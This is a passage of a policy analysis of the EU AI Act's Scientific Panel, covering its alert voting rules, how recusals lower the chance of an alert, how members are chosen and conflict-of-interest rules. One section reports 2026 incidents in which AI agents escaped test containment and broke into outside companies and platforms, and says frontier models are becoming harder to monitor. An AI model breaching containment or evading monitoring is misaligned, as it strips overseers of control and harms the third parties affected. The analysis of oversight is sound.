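The Commission's draft of the regulation, published for consultation in October 2024, would have required a qualified majority for an alert, which is a higher threshold than a simple majority. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argued against this. The institute pointed out that an alert does not automatically place a model in the systemic-risk tier, because the Commission still decides. A mistaken alert therefore does limited damage, while a missed one could leave the Commission without evidence it needs to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The institute also thought a simple majority would make deadlock less likely and allow the panel to keep up with a fast-moving market.

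The institute's case for a lower threshold depends on a mistaken alert doing little harm. Such an alert would take up to two weeks of the AI Office's time, and the provider might have to answer questions or submit to tests. If the news leaked, the provider could also lose customers or see its share price fall. The regulation's preamble gives the "possible implications" for the provider as the reason for requiring a majority. But these effects are minor compared with the harm from the dangerous models that alerts are meant to catch, which supports the institute's case.

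The final regulation requires only a simple majority. Other respondents may have asked for the same change, so the institute's influence is uncertain. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that the Commission also made significant changes on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency.

The institute had less success with its proposals on transparency. It wanted the secretariat to publish alerts without naming the model or provider, and the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision on each alert. The final text requires neither. Together, these measures would have shown the public when the AI Office refused, without explanation, to act on an alert, while protecting providers from being publicly named over unproven accusations.

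### How a recusal becomes a vote against

A simple majority can still be hard to reach, because the rule requires a majority of the panel's members rather than of those who vote. If some members recuse themselves because of an interest in the matter, the number of votes needed stays the same.

Suppose that the evidence justifies an alert, and that each voting member supports it with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If n members vote, the chance of at least 31 votes in favour comes from the binomial distribution:

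P(at least 31) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k), summed from k = 31 to k = n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k supporters from n voters. The table compares the result with the chance of winning a majority of those voting.

| Members voting | Members recused | Average votes in favour | Share of voters needed to reach 31 | Chance of reaching 31 | Chance of a majority of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
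| 60 | 0 | 36 | 52% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 62% | 44.6% | 90.2% |
| 40 | 20 | 24 | 78% | 1.6% | 87.0% |

When every member votes, the alert gets 36 votes on average, five more than it needs. Each recusal removes an average of 0.6 favourable votes but leaves the threshold at 31. After ten recusals, the average is one vote short. After twenty, it is seven short and the alert almost always fails, even though the remaining members are just as likely to support it as before.

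A member who recuses, abstains, is ill or misses the email therefore has the same effect as one who votes no. If the rule required a majority of those voting, a recusal would remove a possible vote from both sides, and the alert's chances would hardly change, as the last column shows. Vacancies, unlike recusals, can lower the threshold. If two members resigned and the Commission had not yet replaced them, the panel would have 58 members and the threshold would fall to 30.

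The rule gives the most protection to providers with the most ties to the panel. If a company has funded or worked with many AI researchers, many members might have to recuse themselves, whereas all 60 could consider an alert about a company with no such ties. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would widen this difference, so a measure meant to limit a company's influence could make an alert against it less likely.

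A fixed threshold prevents a small group from issuing an alert in the panel's name, and it also blocks mistaken alerts. If each member supported an unjustified alert with probability 0.4, it would pass about 4.5% of the time with all 60 voting, and about 0.1% of the time with ten recused. But requiring a minimum number of voters and a majority of the votes cast could also prevent a small group from issuing an alert, without counting absences as votes against.

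Recusals are much less likely to block requests for information. If 20 members were recused and each of the other 40 supported a request with probability 0.6, the request would still get the necessary 20 votes about 93% of the time. The panel might therefore be able to investigate a company but not to issue an alert about what it found.

### When members influence one another

The calculation assumes that members decide independently. In practice, they would read the same draft, listen to the same rapporteur and probably defer to the same few specialists, so their votes would be correlated. Many members would accept or reject a draft together, depending on how persuasive it was.

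Suppose the draft is equally likely to be persuasive or unpersuasive. Each member supports a persuasive draft with probability 0.8 and an unpersuasive one with probability 0.4. The average probability of support is still 0.6, but the chance of reaching 31 votes is now about 52% if all 60 members vote, 50% if ten are recused and 37% if twenty are recused.

Correlation between members' votes makes the full panel less reliable, because independent errors mostly cancel out among 60 people but a shared error does not. Correlation also reduces the effect of recusals, because a persuasive draft can win 31 votes even from a smaller panel. The sudden drop from 92.5% to 1.6% is therefore partly a result of assuming that members vote independently, although recusals reduce the alert's chances with or without that assumption.

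Real members would also differ in what they know. Those who recuse themselves because they have worked with a provider may understand its models best. Without them, the remaining voters could be less sure of the evidence, which would lower their support below 0.6. Neither version of the example includes this effect.

### What the rules of procedure could change

The regulation leaves the details of voting to the panel's rules of procedure. The secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes these rules, and the panel adopts them by simple majority with the secretariat's agreement. The rules must cover conflicts of interest and voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline.

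A silence procedure could reverse the problem, because members who failed to reply would count as supporters. It is unclear whether the panel may use one for alerts. An alert needs a decision by "at least a simple majority of the members", and a provider could argue in court that silence is not a vote. The rules would also have to stop a recused member's silence from counting in favour, or someone with a conflict of interest would help pass the alert.

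The panel can add more specific procedures for alerts, though it cannot set a threshold lower than the regulation's. It might try to define "members" as those entitled to vote on the matter, but the regulation does not clearly allow this. The Commission could settle the question by amending the regulation so that recused members do not count towards the total.

The secretariat must publish the panel's rules of procedure once the panel has adopted them. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, includes members' biographies and declarations but no rules of procedure. The EU's other advisory bodies have moved faster, with the Advisory Forum adopting its rules on 16 November and the AI Board endorsing new ones two days later (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Until the panel publishes its rules, outsiders cannot tell how it would treat recusals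 in a vote on an alert.

### The panel's work in 2026

The panel had an urgent subject within two months of its appointment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside companies during cybersecurity tests. Both providers told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

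The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU about a hijacked German wiki. The Next Web reported that outside researchers had discovered the breakout, which OpenAI and the AI Office had both missed. A panel of scientists with contacts across the field could help in such cases, since colleagues might tell its members about a problem before the provider notices it.

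On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed loss-of-control incidents, in which models act outside the limits people set for them. They also discussed how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

Virkkunen announced a few days later that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, adds that the Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient.

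The panel helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic after its special meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. Uuk, summarising a report by the news site Rapporteur, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question may have come from the panel, which had discussed the subject on 9 October, but the Commission has not said who wrote which question.

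This cooperation seems to have taken place outside the formal procedure for information requests. The Commission describes the panel as contributing to the Office's requests, and does not mention a rapporteur or a vote by one third of the members. Working this way is quicker, and the Office gets better questions. But the regulation's rules on access cover only documents that the Commission obtains at the panel's request, so they do not entitle panel members to read the answers to questions the members contributed to the Office's requests.

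The companies may also dispute the Office's authority over the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. If the Act applied to a model only after its provider placed it on the market, an alert about a model still in testing might fail, however serious the danger.

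The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it needed scientific help, and invited members to suggest topics of their own. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- methods of evaluating models;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI;
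- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still working out what to do in each area. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, had also met the Advisory Forum and the AI Board that month to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by late November, and neither its page on the panel nor its account of the November meeting mentions one. The panel could have issued one privately, since the regulation does not require alerts to be published, but there is no sign that it did. It also had no obvious reason to issue one over the summer's incidents, because the AI Office already knew about them and was questioning the companies. An alert would have added little beyond the two-week deadline. The procedure will face a harder test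 when the panel's members suspect a danger that the Office has not noticed or does not want to pursue.

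## Who gets the seats

An alert from the EU's Scientific Panel needs 31 votes, so whoever picks the members has much influence over which warnings reach the AI Office. The European Commission picked scientists for their expertise, within limits on nationality. California's legislature wanted to reserve some seats on its board for particular groups. British law gives people from outside medicine and embryo research a majority on the authority that regulates fertility treatment. Two successive US administrations filled advisory boards largely with company leaders.

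### Scientists chosen for expertise

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked applicants for a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, along with "proven scientific impact" on research into AI or its effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- testing what models can do and how they tend to behave;
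- methods of assessing risk;
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks;
- misuse and harm in deployment, including weapons, manipulation and discrimination;
- the use of models in cyberattacks;
- the security of providers' own systems;
- risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception and self-replication;
- measurement of the computing power used in training.

Members needed expertise in only one area, so the panel's breadth depends on the mix of people. A specialist in biological weapons may know little about measuring computing power, but can vote on an alert that depends on that measurement.

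More than 1,000 people applied for the 60 places, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where panel member Judith Simon works. The Commission keeps qualified applicants it did not appoint on a reserve list, and normally uses that list to replace members. The Future of Life Institute had wanted a new call for applications for each replacement, because a list drawn up at the start of a term may lack the newest expertise.

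The implementing regulation sets the limits on nationality. The Commission must appoint at least one and at most three nationals from each EU member state, and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are outside the EU but apply its single-market rules. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. The Commission may depart from the one-to-three rule if a country has no qualified applicant, or if the rule would leave important areas of expertise uncovered. The four-fifths rule has no such exception. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

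### The argument over national quotas

Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and took part in the AI Act negotiations at a technical level, opposed the quotas before the Commission made its choice. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he attributes them to pressure from the member states, which had to approve the implementing regulation. Because advanced AI is a young field, he doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with it. He argued that the Commission should at least use the exception for gaps in expertise, and preferably ignore nationality and look for researchers with a record of following the newest models and challenging companies' claims about them.

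Zenner wanted third-party evaluators, who have learned what models can do and what risks they pose while working outside the leading companies. Zenner also wanted researchers in their 20s and 30s who are helping to shape advanced AI and have time for the work, rather than "a panel of retirees". As evidence, Zenner pointed to the code of practice for general-purpose models, crediting much of its success with companies to vice-chairs who had hands-on expertise and put in long hours. Earlier EU expert groups, by contrast, had consisted of AI generalists close to public policy but far from the technology, with "rather mixed" results.

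The case for appointing specialists is stronger than the case for appointing young researchers. Practical knowledge of large models goes out of date quickly, and younger researchers are more likely to have it, but the Commission can ask candidates about it directly instead of judging by age. An older scientist may also have seen how companies and regulators behaved in earlier disputes over risk.

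The regulation's preamble justifies the quotas as a way to achieve "fair geographical representation". There are also practical reasons for them. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act and can ask the panel for help, which is easier if some members know their country's institutions and language. The quotas may also make it harder for governments to dismiss an alert as the work of a few large states.

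The quotas also had support outside government. The Future of Life Institute, which has no national interest to defend, argued in 2024 for at least one member per country, with no exception for gaps in expertise. It expected the rule to stop any state from dominating while leaving room for experts from outside Europe, since knowledge of AI risks is scarce everywhere. The 48 Europeans would still control any decision by simple majority and could issue an alert by themselves, which the 12 members from elsewhere could not do.

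### What the quotas produced

The European Commission's list of members includes nationals of all 27 EU states, plus one each from Iceland and Norway. Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 European Economic Area countries without a member. Nationals of these countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum. Of the other 11 members, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

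The rule goes by nationality, and many AI researchers have moved abroad. Zenner's fear about small countries assumed that their experts would have to be found at home. Veselka Boeva, the member from Bulgaria, works at a Swedish university, according to HINTS's *Researcher joins European Comission's AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Mantas Mazeika, one of two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at an American non-profit, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed* (2026). This mobility also weakens one argument for the quotas, because someone who left a country years ago may know little about its regulators.

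Under the regulation, members serve in a personal capacity and must act in the public interest, so a Spanish member has no duty to speak for Spain. National seats still cause some confusion. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, congratulated ten of its scientists on their appointment and described each as "representing" a country.

The upper limit may have kept out more good candidates than the lower one. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden all have the maximum of three members, so a fourth candidate from any of them could have joined only if the Commission had used the exception. The limit on members from outside the 30 countries would have allowed one more. The Commission has not published the names of the candidates it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how many good ones the quotas kept out.

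### Where the members work

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The table sorts 17 of the 60 members by employer. It draws on the announcements already mentioned, on others from the University of Cambridge and the Medical University of Vienna (MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026)), and on an OECD profile, *Julia Mykhailiuk*, written before the panel existed.

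| Type of employer | Number | Members, with nationality |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute in the EU | 10 | Abdelnabi (Egypt), Andriushchenko (Ukraine), Boeva (Bulgaria), Cygert (Poland), de Rijke (Netherlands), Del Ser (Spain), Fritz (Germany), Heintz (Sweden), Samwald (Austria), Simon (Germany) |
| University outside the EU | 5 | Abate (Italy), Hernández-Orallo (Spain), Jin (China), Ó hÉigeartaigh (Ireland), Pacchiardi (Italy) |
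| Independent research organisation | 1 | Mazeika (Lithuania) |
| Civil-society organisation | 1 | Mykhailiuk (Norway) |

Universities are quick to publicise such appointments, so these 17 are probably more academic than the panel as a whole. The other 43 include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organisations test advanced models without building commercial ones, so Zenner's third-party evaluators did get onto the panel.

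Five of the 15 academics in the table have their main post outside the EU. Three of the five, including the panel's chair, are at Cambridge. This suggests the Commission put expertise ahead of keeping the work inside Europe. It also shows how small the field is. Many of the people qualified to judge large models know one another, have worked in the same few places and may share assumptions about which dangers matter most.

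The call includes fundamental rights and discrimination, but as items within largely technical areas. A teacher or hospital patient who had seen a model go wrong would not have qualified without a research record. Excluding such people is a reasonable trade-off for a panel whose main job is to recognise dangerous models. It would be much harder to defend if the panel decided how much danger the public should accept.

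### Reserved seats in California

The authors of California's SB 1047 took a different approach to the Board of Frontier Models. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* placed the board inside the state's Government Operations Agency but made it independent of the Department of Technology. In the final version of the bill, it had nine seats:

| Seats | Who would fill them | Who would appoint them |
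|---|---|---|
| 1 | A member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | A member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
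| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | Not specified | Senate Rules Committee |

Only two of the nine seats were reserved for representatives of particular interests. Five required expertise in a subject, and the other two were open to anyone.

The board could have blocked the agency's rules on which models the law covered. The agency would have had to update those rules by January 2027 and every year after that. An earlier version would also have given the board staff, through amendments described by the California State Assembly that put a Frontier Model Division, which was to oversee developers, under the board's control. The legislature later dropped the division.

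Reserving a seat guarantees that a board includes someone with a particular kind of knowledge. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify, worried that lawmakers were writing rules with closed commercial models in mind. An open-source developer on the board could have pointed out that a company cannot switch off a model once thousands of people have copied it. The seat for a weapons expert would have protected the board against losing that expertise when a member resigned. The EU's panel could lose its weapons specialists this way, and the Commission would only have to "aim" for continuity when replacing them.

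However, people in reserved seats may feel obliged to defend the groups they represent, even when the evidence is against them. Groups without a reserved seat are also at a permanent disadvantage. SB 1047 named the AI industry but not workers, consumers or patients, who could have been represented only through the two unspecified places. By Stigler's reasoning, the groups with the most at stake will fight hardest over who gets a seat.

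To limit the industry's influence, the bill barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. An engineer with shares in Google or OpenAI could not have taken the industry seat. Someone from a smaller firm that builds products on large models probably could have, but would have known less about how the largest developers train and test them.

The governor would have chosen five of the board's nine members, so a governor who opposed strict rules could have tried to appoint a majority that would block them. Senate confirmation would have been the main obstacle.

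Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The veto is therefore little evidence of whether the board was well designed. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety practices but does not create a similar board.

Lawmakers can also give an interested party a seat without a vote. Industry representatives on the FDA's drug advisory committees join the discussion but do not vote. The other members can hear what companies know about practical difficulties, but industry cannot cast a deciding vote.

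### A majority from outside the field

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. It grew out of a 1984 report by a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee thought that a body deciding such questions should not consist mainly of doctors and scientists, and Parliament wrote this into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

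The Act defines insiders broadly to include anyone who is or has been a doctor, has kept or used embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or has commissioned or funded research that involves this. No insider may be chair or deputy chair. Insiders must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. With 12 other members, that means four or five insiders.

The limit also covers former practitioners, so a retired doctor still counts toward it. An equivalent rule for AI would have to count people who left a model developer years ago, as well as academics who train their own models.

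An outsider majority makes it difficult for a profession to approve its own work, and it suits questions that science cannot settle, such as what researchers may do to a human embryo. But outsiders still depend on insiders for the facts, so the authority takes advice from scientists before it decides. Before the authority allowed mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a donor's egg to prevent an inherited disease, a panel of scientists reviewed its safety and effectiveness four times between 2011 and 2016. Parliament legalised the treatment in 2015, and the authority agreed in December 2016 to let clinics apply to offer it.

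The British limits would change the EU panel a great deal. The panel has 58 members apart from the chair and vice-chair, so between 20 and 28 of them could be insiders. With the chair and vice-chair, outsiders would hold at least 32 seats, enough to issue an alert over the objections of every member who had built a large model. That might be useful if the insiders were protecting their profession, but if they had noticed a mistake in the evidence, the alert would embarrass the panel and help the provider. A majority of outsiders makes more sense for a body that can permit or forbid, such as the certifier that Bockting and colleagues proposed, than for one that has to recognise technical dangers early.

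Scientists can also benefit from outside members while keeping their majority. In 1974, molecular biologists led by Paul Berg called for a pause in some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to recommend safety rules. Its first members were scientists, and critics objected that researchers were writing rules for their own experiments.

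The committee soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, enlarged it to 25 members. He included more people with knowledge of law, public health and the environment, but scientists stayed in the majority.

The committee relaxed most of the restrictions over the next few years, as experience suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than scientists had first thought. Some researchers had feared that public members would obstruct their work, but the new members may have made it easier to relax the rules, because the decision looked less self-serving when people with nothing to gain had voted for it. The evidence on safety probably mattered more, though.

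The outsiders' influence is easier to see in the committee's later work on gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. In the 1980s the ethicist, LeRoy Walters, led the working group that drew up the questions researchers had to answer before a trial. Besides the biology, they had to explain how they would choose among patients, obtain consent and protect privacy. A committee of molecular biologists might have thought of these questions too, but its members would not have been trained to ask them. NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials in 2019, by which time it thought other regulators covered them adequately.

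### Industry leaders

The US Department of Homeland Security created its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. Of its 22 original members, 13 were company executives. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, as well as executives from an airline and an oil company. The rest were mostly public officials and leaders of civil-rights and research organisations. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was one of the few AI researchers.

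A board like this has knowledge and authority that a panel of professors lacks. The head of an airline can explain where a faulty model would do most damage, and the head of an AI company can promise a change and order staff to make it. Chief executives are less useful as a source of technical evidence, because they may know only what the engineers who tested a model reported to them.

The executives also had a clear conflict of interest, because they were advising the government on how their own companies should behave. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that recommended voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. Voluntary measures suited the companies, but that is poor evidence that the companies weakened the advice, because the department had no general power to regulate AI developers. The board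 did not last long enough to provide better evidence, because the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025, after the change of administration.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has moved in the same direction. It advises the White House on science and technology policy in general. Under President Biden, most of its members were university scientists. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 with room for up to 24 members. The first 13 appointments, in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Nearly all the others also lead or invest in technology companies. John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the clearest exception, though he has also co-founded a quantum-computing company.

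Company leaders can give a president useful advice on research funding, chip factories or the supply of electricity. But a council of this kind cannot serve as a second source of information about AI companies, because much of its information would come from the people who run them. The council's title does not reflect the change in membership. The order that re-established it asks for distinguished people from outside the federal government, which could mean chemists or chip-makers, so each president can decide who counts as a science adviser.

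The EU's regulation leaves less room for industry appointments. Members of the Scientific Panel may not be employed by an AI provider during their term, so Zuckerberg could not join even if he met the scientific and nationality criteria.

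## Which ties to companies should disqualify an expert

The EU's ban on employees keeps company executives off the Scientific Panel, but most AI researchers with ties to the industry do not work for a provider. Their ties are past jobs, research grants, free computing power or contracts to test new models. A regulator that excluded everyone with such a tie would lose many of the people who know the models best, but ignoring the ties could leave it hearing the companies' views from people it believed to be independent.

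### How each tie could affect an expert

A provider's employee depends on it for a salary and a career. The tie weakens when the person leaves, but former staff may still have friends at the company, hope to return or own its shares. They may also have signed contracts that outlast the job. In May 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then released most of them from the promise. A panel member still bound by such an agreement could hardly vote for an alert about the company's model.

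An expert who owns shares has a direct stake in the outcome, since an alert could lower the shares' value. Selling them removes the stake, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

A research grant from a company creates a conflict of interest mainly because the researcher will want another one. Computing credits, which let a researcher use a company's models or servers for free, create the same conflict but are easier to overlook because no money changes hands. Experiments on large models can cost more than a university department can afford, so a laboratory that relies on credits may have to stop work if the company withdraws them.

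Companies also pay outsiders to test models for dangerous behaviour. A company may want its testers to report serious problems to it, but it may not hire them again if they take the same findings to a regulator.

The least direct tie is a grant from a donor who has invested in a company. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is a major donor to research on AI safety. A researcher with a grant from such a donor may never deal with the company, but an alert about its models could cost the donor money. It is hard to predict how this would influence the researcher, because a donor who funds research into the dangers of AI may want to hear about them.

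Strong opinions are different from ties to companies. The conflict-of-interest policy of the IPCC (2024), the UN's panel on climate science, defines a conflict as a chance of direct and material gain from what the panel publishes. Under the policy, a sincerely held view does not count as a conflict, though those who choose the panel's authors should balance competing biases. By that definition, neither a scientist who expects AI to cause a catastrophe nor one who thinks the idea absurd has a conflict of interest. A grant from a donor who owns AI shares would probably not count either, since the donor, not the scientist, stands to gain.

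### Managing conflicts or eliminating them

A regulator can exclude people with a given tie from the council. A cooling-off period extends the exclusion for a fixed time after the tie ends. Recusal lets members keep their seats but removes them from matters in which they have an interest. A waiver makes an exception for someone whose expertise the council cannot find elsewhere. Published declarations let journalists, companies and other members see a tie and object to it, but do not restrict anyone.

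The AI Act relies mainly on the milder tools. Article 68, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires each expert to publish a declaration of interests and requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, thinks managing conflicts of interest is not enough. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission, argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL expected the Commission to find enough experts without conflicts, because European governments already fund excellent academics.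 If it could not, ICCL suggested, experts with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum.

Zenner, who wanted specialists on the panel, accepts members with ties to the industry as long as enough others have none and the panel is impartial as a group. Many of the best people in AI have research grants, testing contracts or policy work connected with the industry.

They disagree partly about how many qualified people have no ties. The large number of applications seems to support ICCL, but the Commission has not said how many applicants were both qualified and free of ties. They also disagree about whether impartiality belongs to each member or to the whole group. A panel of 60 can outvote a few biased members, but it is less well protected if one of them leads the work on an alert, because the others may see only that person's summary of the confidential evidence.

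### What Article 10 bars

The Commission originally planned a stricter rule. According to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the draft regulation of October 2024 would have prohibited experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider. That would have excluded shareholders and probably many researchers with company grants. ICCL wanted the Commission to go further and disqualify any applicant who declared a conflict.

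The Commission instead narrowed its condition. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the final version requires experts to be independent from providers, rather than free of any conflict of interest, and does not expressly count work for a think tank against them.

Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation bars experts from being employed by a provider or being in a contractual relationship with one during their term of office, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The quoted clause may limit the ban to jobs and contracts that could affect an expert's judgement, or it may just explain why the ban exists. The Commission's call for applications states the ban without this clause, but only the regulation is binding.

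The regulation's ban on contracts with providers makes more sense if it covers only some contracts. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, so a ban on all contracts with providers would leave almost nobody eligible. But the narrower reading requires someone to decide which contracts matter, and the regulation does not explain how.

On either reading, the ban covers only the expert's own job and contracts. When a company funds university research, the agreement is usually with the university, so a professor could run a laboratory largely on a provider's money without being its employee or having a contract with it. The regulation's ban applies only during the term of office, and the European Commission's call extended it only to the time of applying. An engineer could therefore leave a provider one week, apply to the panel the next, and return to the provider as soon as the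 term ended.

Applicants must declare many of the ties that Article 10 allows. The table compares the ban, on its narrower reading, with the Commission's declaration form.

| Tie | Does Article 10 bar it? | What the expert must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at a provider | Yes, if it could affect independence | The job |
| Past job at a provider | No, unless a contract that could affect independence is still in force | Jobs in the past five years |
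| Shares in a provider | No | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of the votes |
| Research grant from a provider | Only if the expert personally has a contract that could affect independence | Grants in the past five years, including those to the expert's institution |
| Computing credits | Same as for grants | Same as for grants, as non-monetary support |
| Paid testing | Yes for the expert's own contract, if it could affect independence; no for an employer's contract | The expert's own work in the past five years, and support for the expert's research institution |
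| Grant from a donor who invests in AI companies | No | The grant, if the donor has an interest in the panel's field, but not the donor's investments |

The form has two gaps. A professor with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would not have to list any of that €45,000 as a financial interest. The question on research support covers who gave a grant but not where that donor got the money. Applicants could mention both under the final question, which covers anything else that might undermine their independence, but it is so general that a less scrupulous applicant would have an excuse for leaving them out.

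If an applicant answers "yes", Commission officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. They can then reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, from drafting opinions or from votes. The AI Office also checks applicants against public information, such as their publications. Members must update their declarations when circumstances change, and the Office can dismiss those who break the rules.

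The Commission publishes the declarations and biographies of all 60 members, but the regulation does not require it to publish what it did about the interests they declared. An outsider can learn that a member has a grant from a provider and still not find out whether the Commission excluded that member from the provider's case.

### Undisclosed interests at the UN

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has provoked a dispute over whether the public should see its members' declarations of interest. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. They write an annual assessment of AI's opportunities and risks but have no part in regulation.

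The EU and UN panels have very different rules on industry ties, though they share one member, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. According to the UN's *Panel Members*, the UN panel's 40 members include people who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Those who work for the first four companies would have to leave their jobs to join the EU panel, unless the Commission decided that the job could not affect their independence.

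Industry can be more involved in an assessment that does not lead to enforcement than in an alert about a particular model. Company researchers may know of unpublished results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group, and a separate council through which companies could give their views. A limit stops company researchers from dominating the group, but readers still need to know who they are and what other interests they have.

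According to the UN's *FAQ*, which predates the dispute, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The *FAQ* does not specify who receives the disclosures or whether anyone else can read them.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They noted that the panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune) but had not disclosed the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was in money. They stressed that none of this was evidence of capture, but objected that the public had to take the panel's independence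 on trust.

Other scientific bodies vary widely in how they disclose experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel could therefore have collected declarations without publishing them, as the IPCC does, but it would also need a committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues called for such a committee, with rules on recusal, because they thought disclosure alone would not be enough.

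The way governments set up the panel may explain part of the problem. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity have assemblies of member states that decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

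The researchers also worried about where the panel gets its evidence. The panel warned in its report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on data from developers and people close to them. Perfect declarations of interest would not solve that problem, because even a member with no ties to any company may have only company data to work with.

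They also complained that the report concentrated on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, in line with the research of some prominent members. The IPCC would treat this as bias rather than a conflict of interest. Publishing members' shareholdings would not help, but choosing a wider range of members might. Tucker and colleagues asked for a clear account of how the panel ranks its topics, which might also help.

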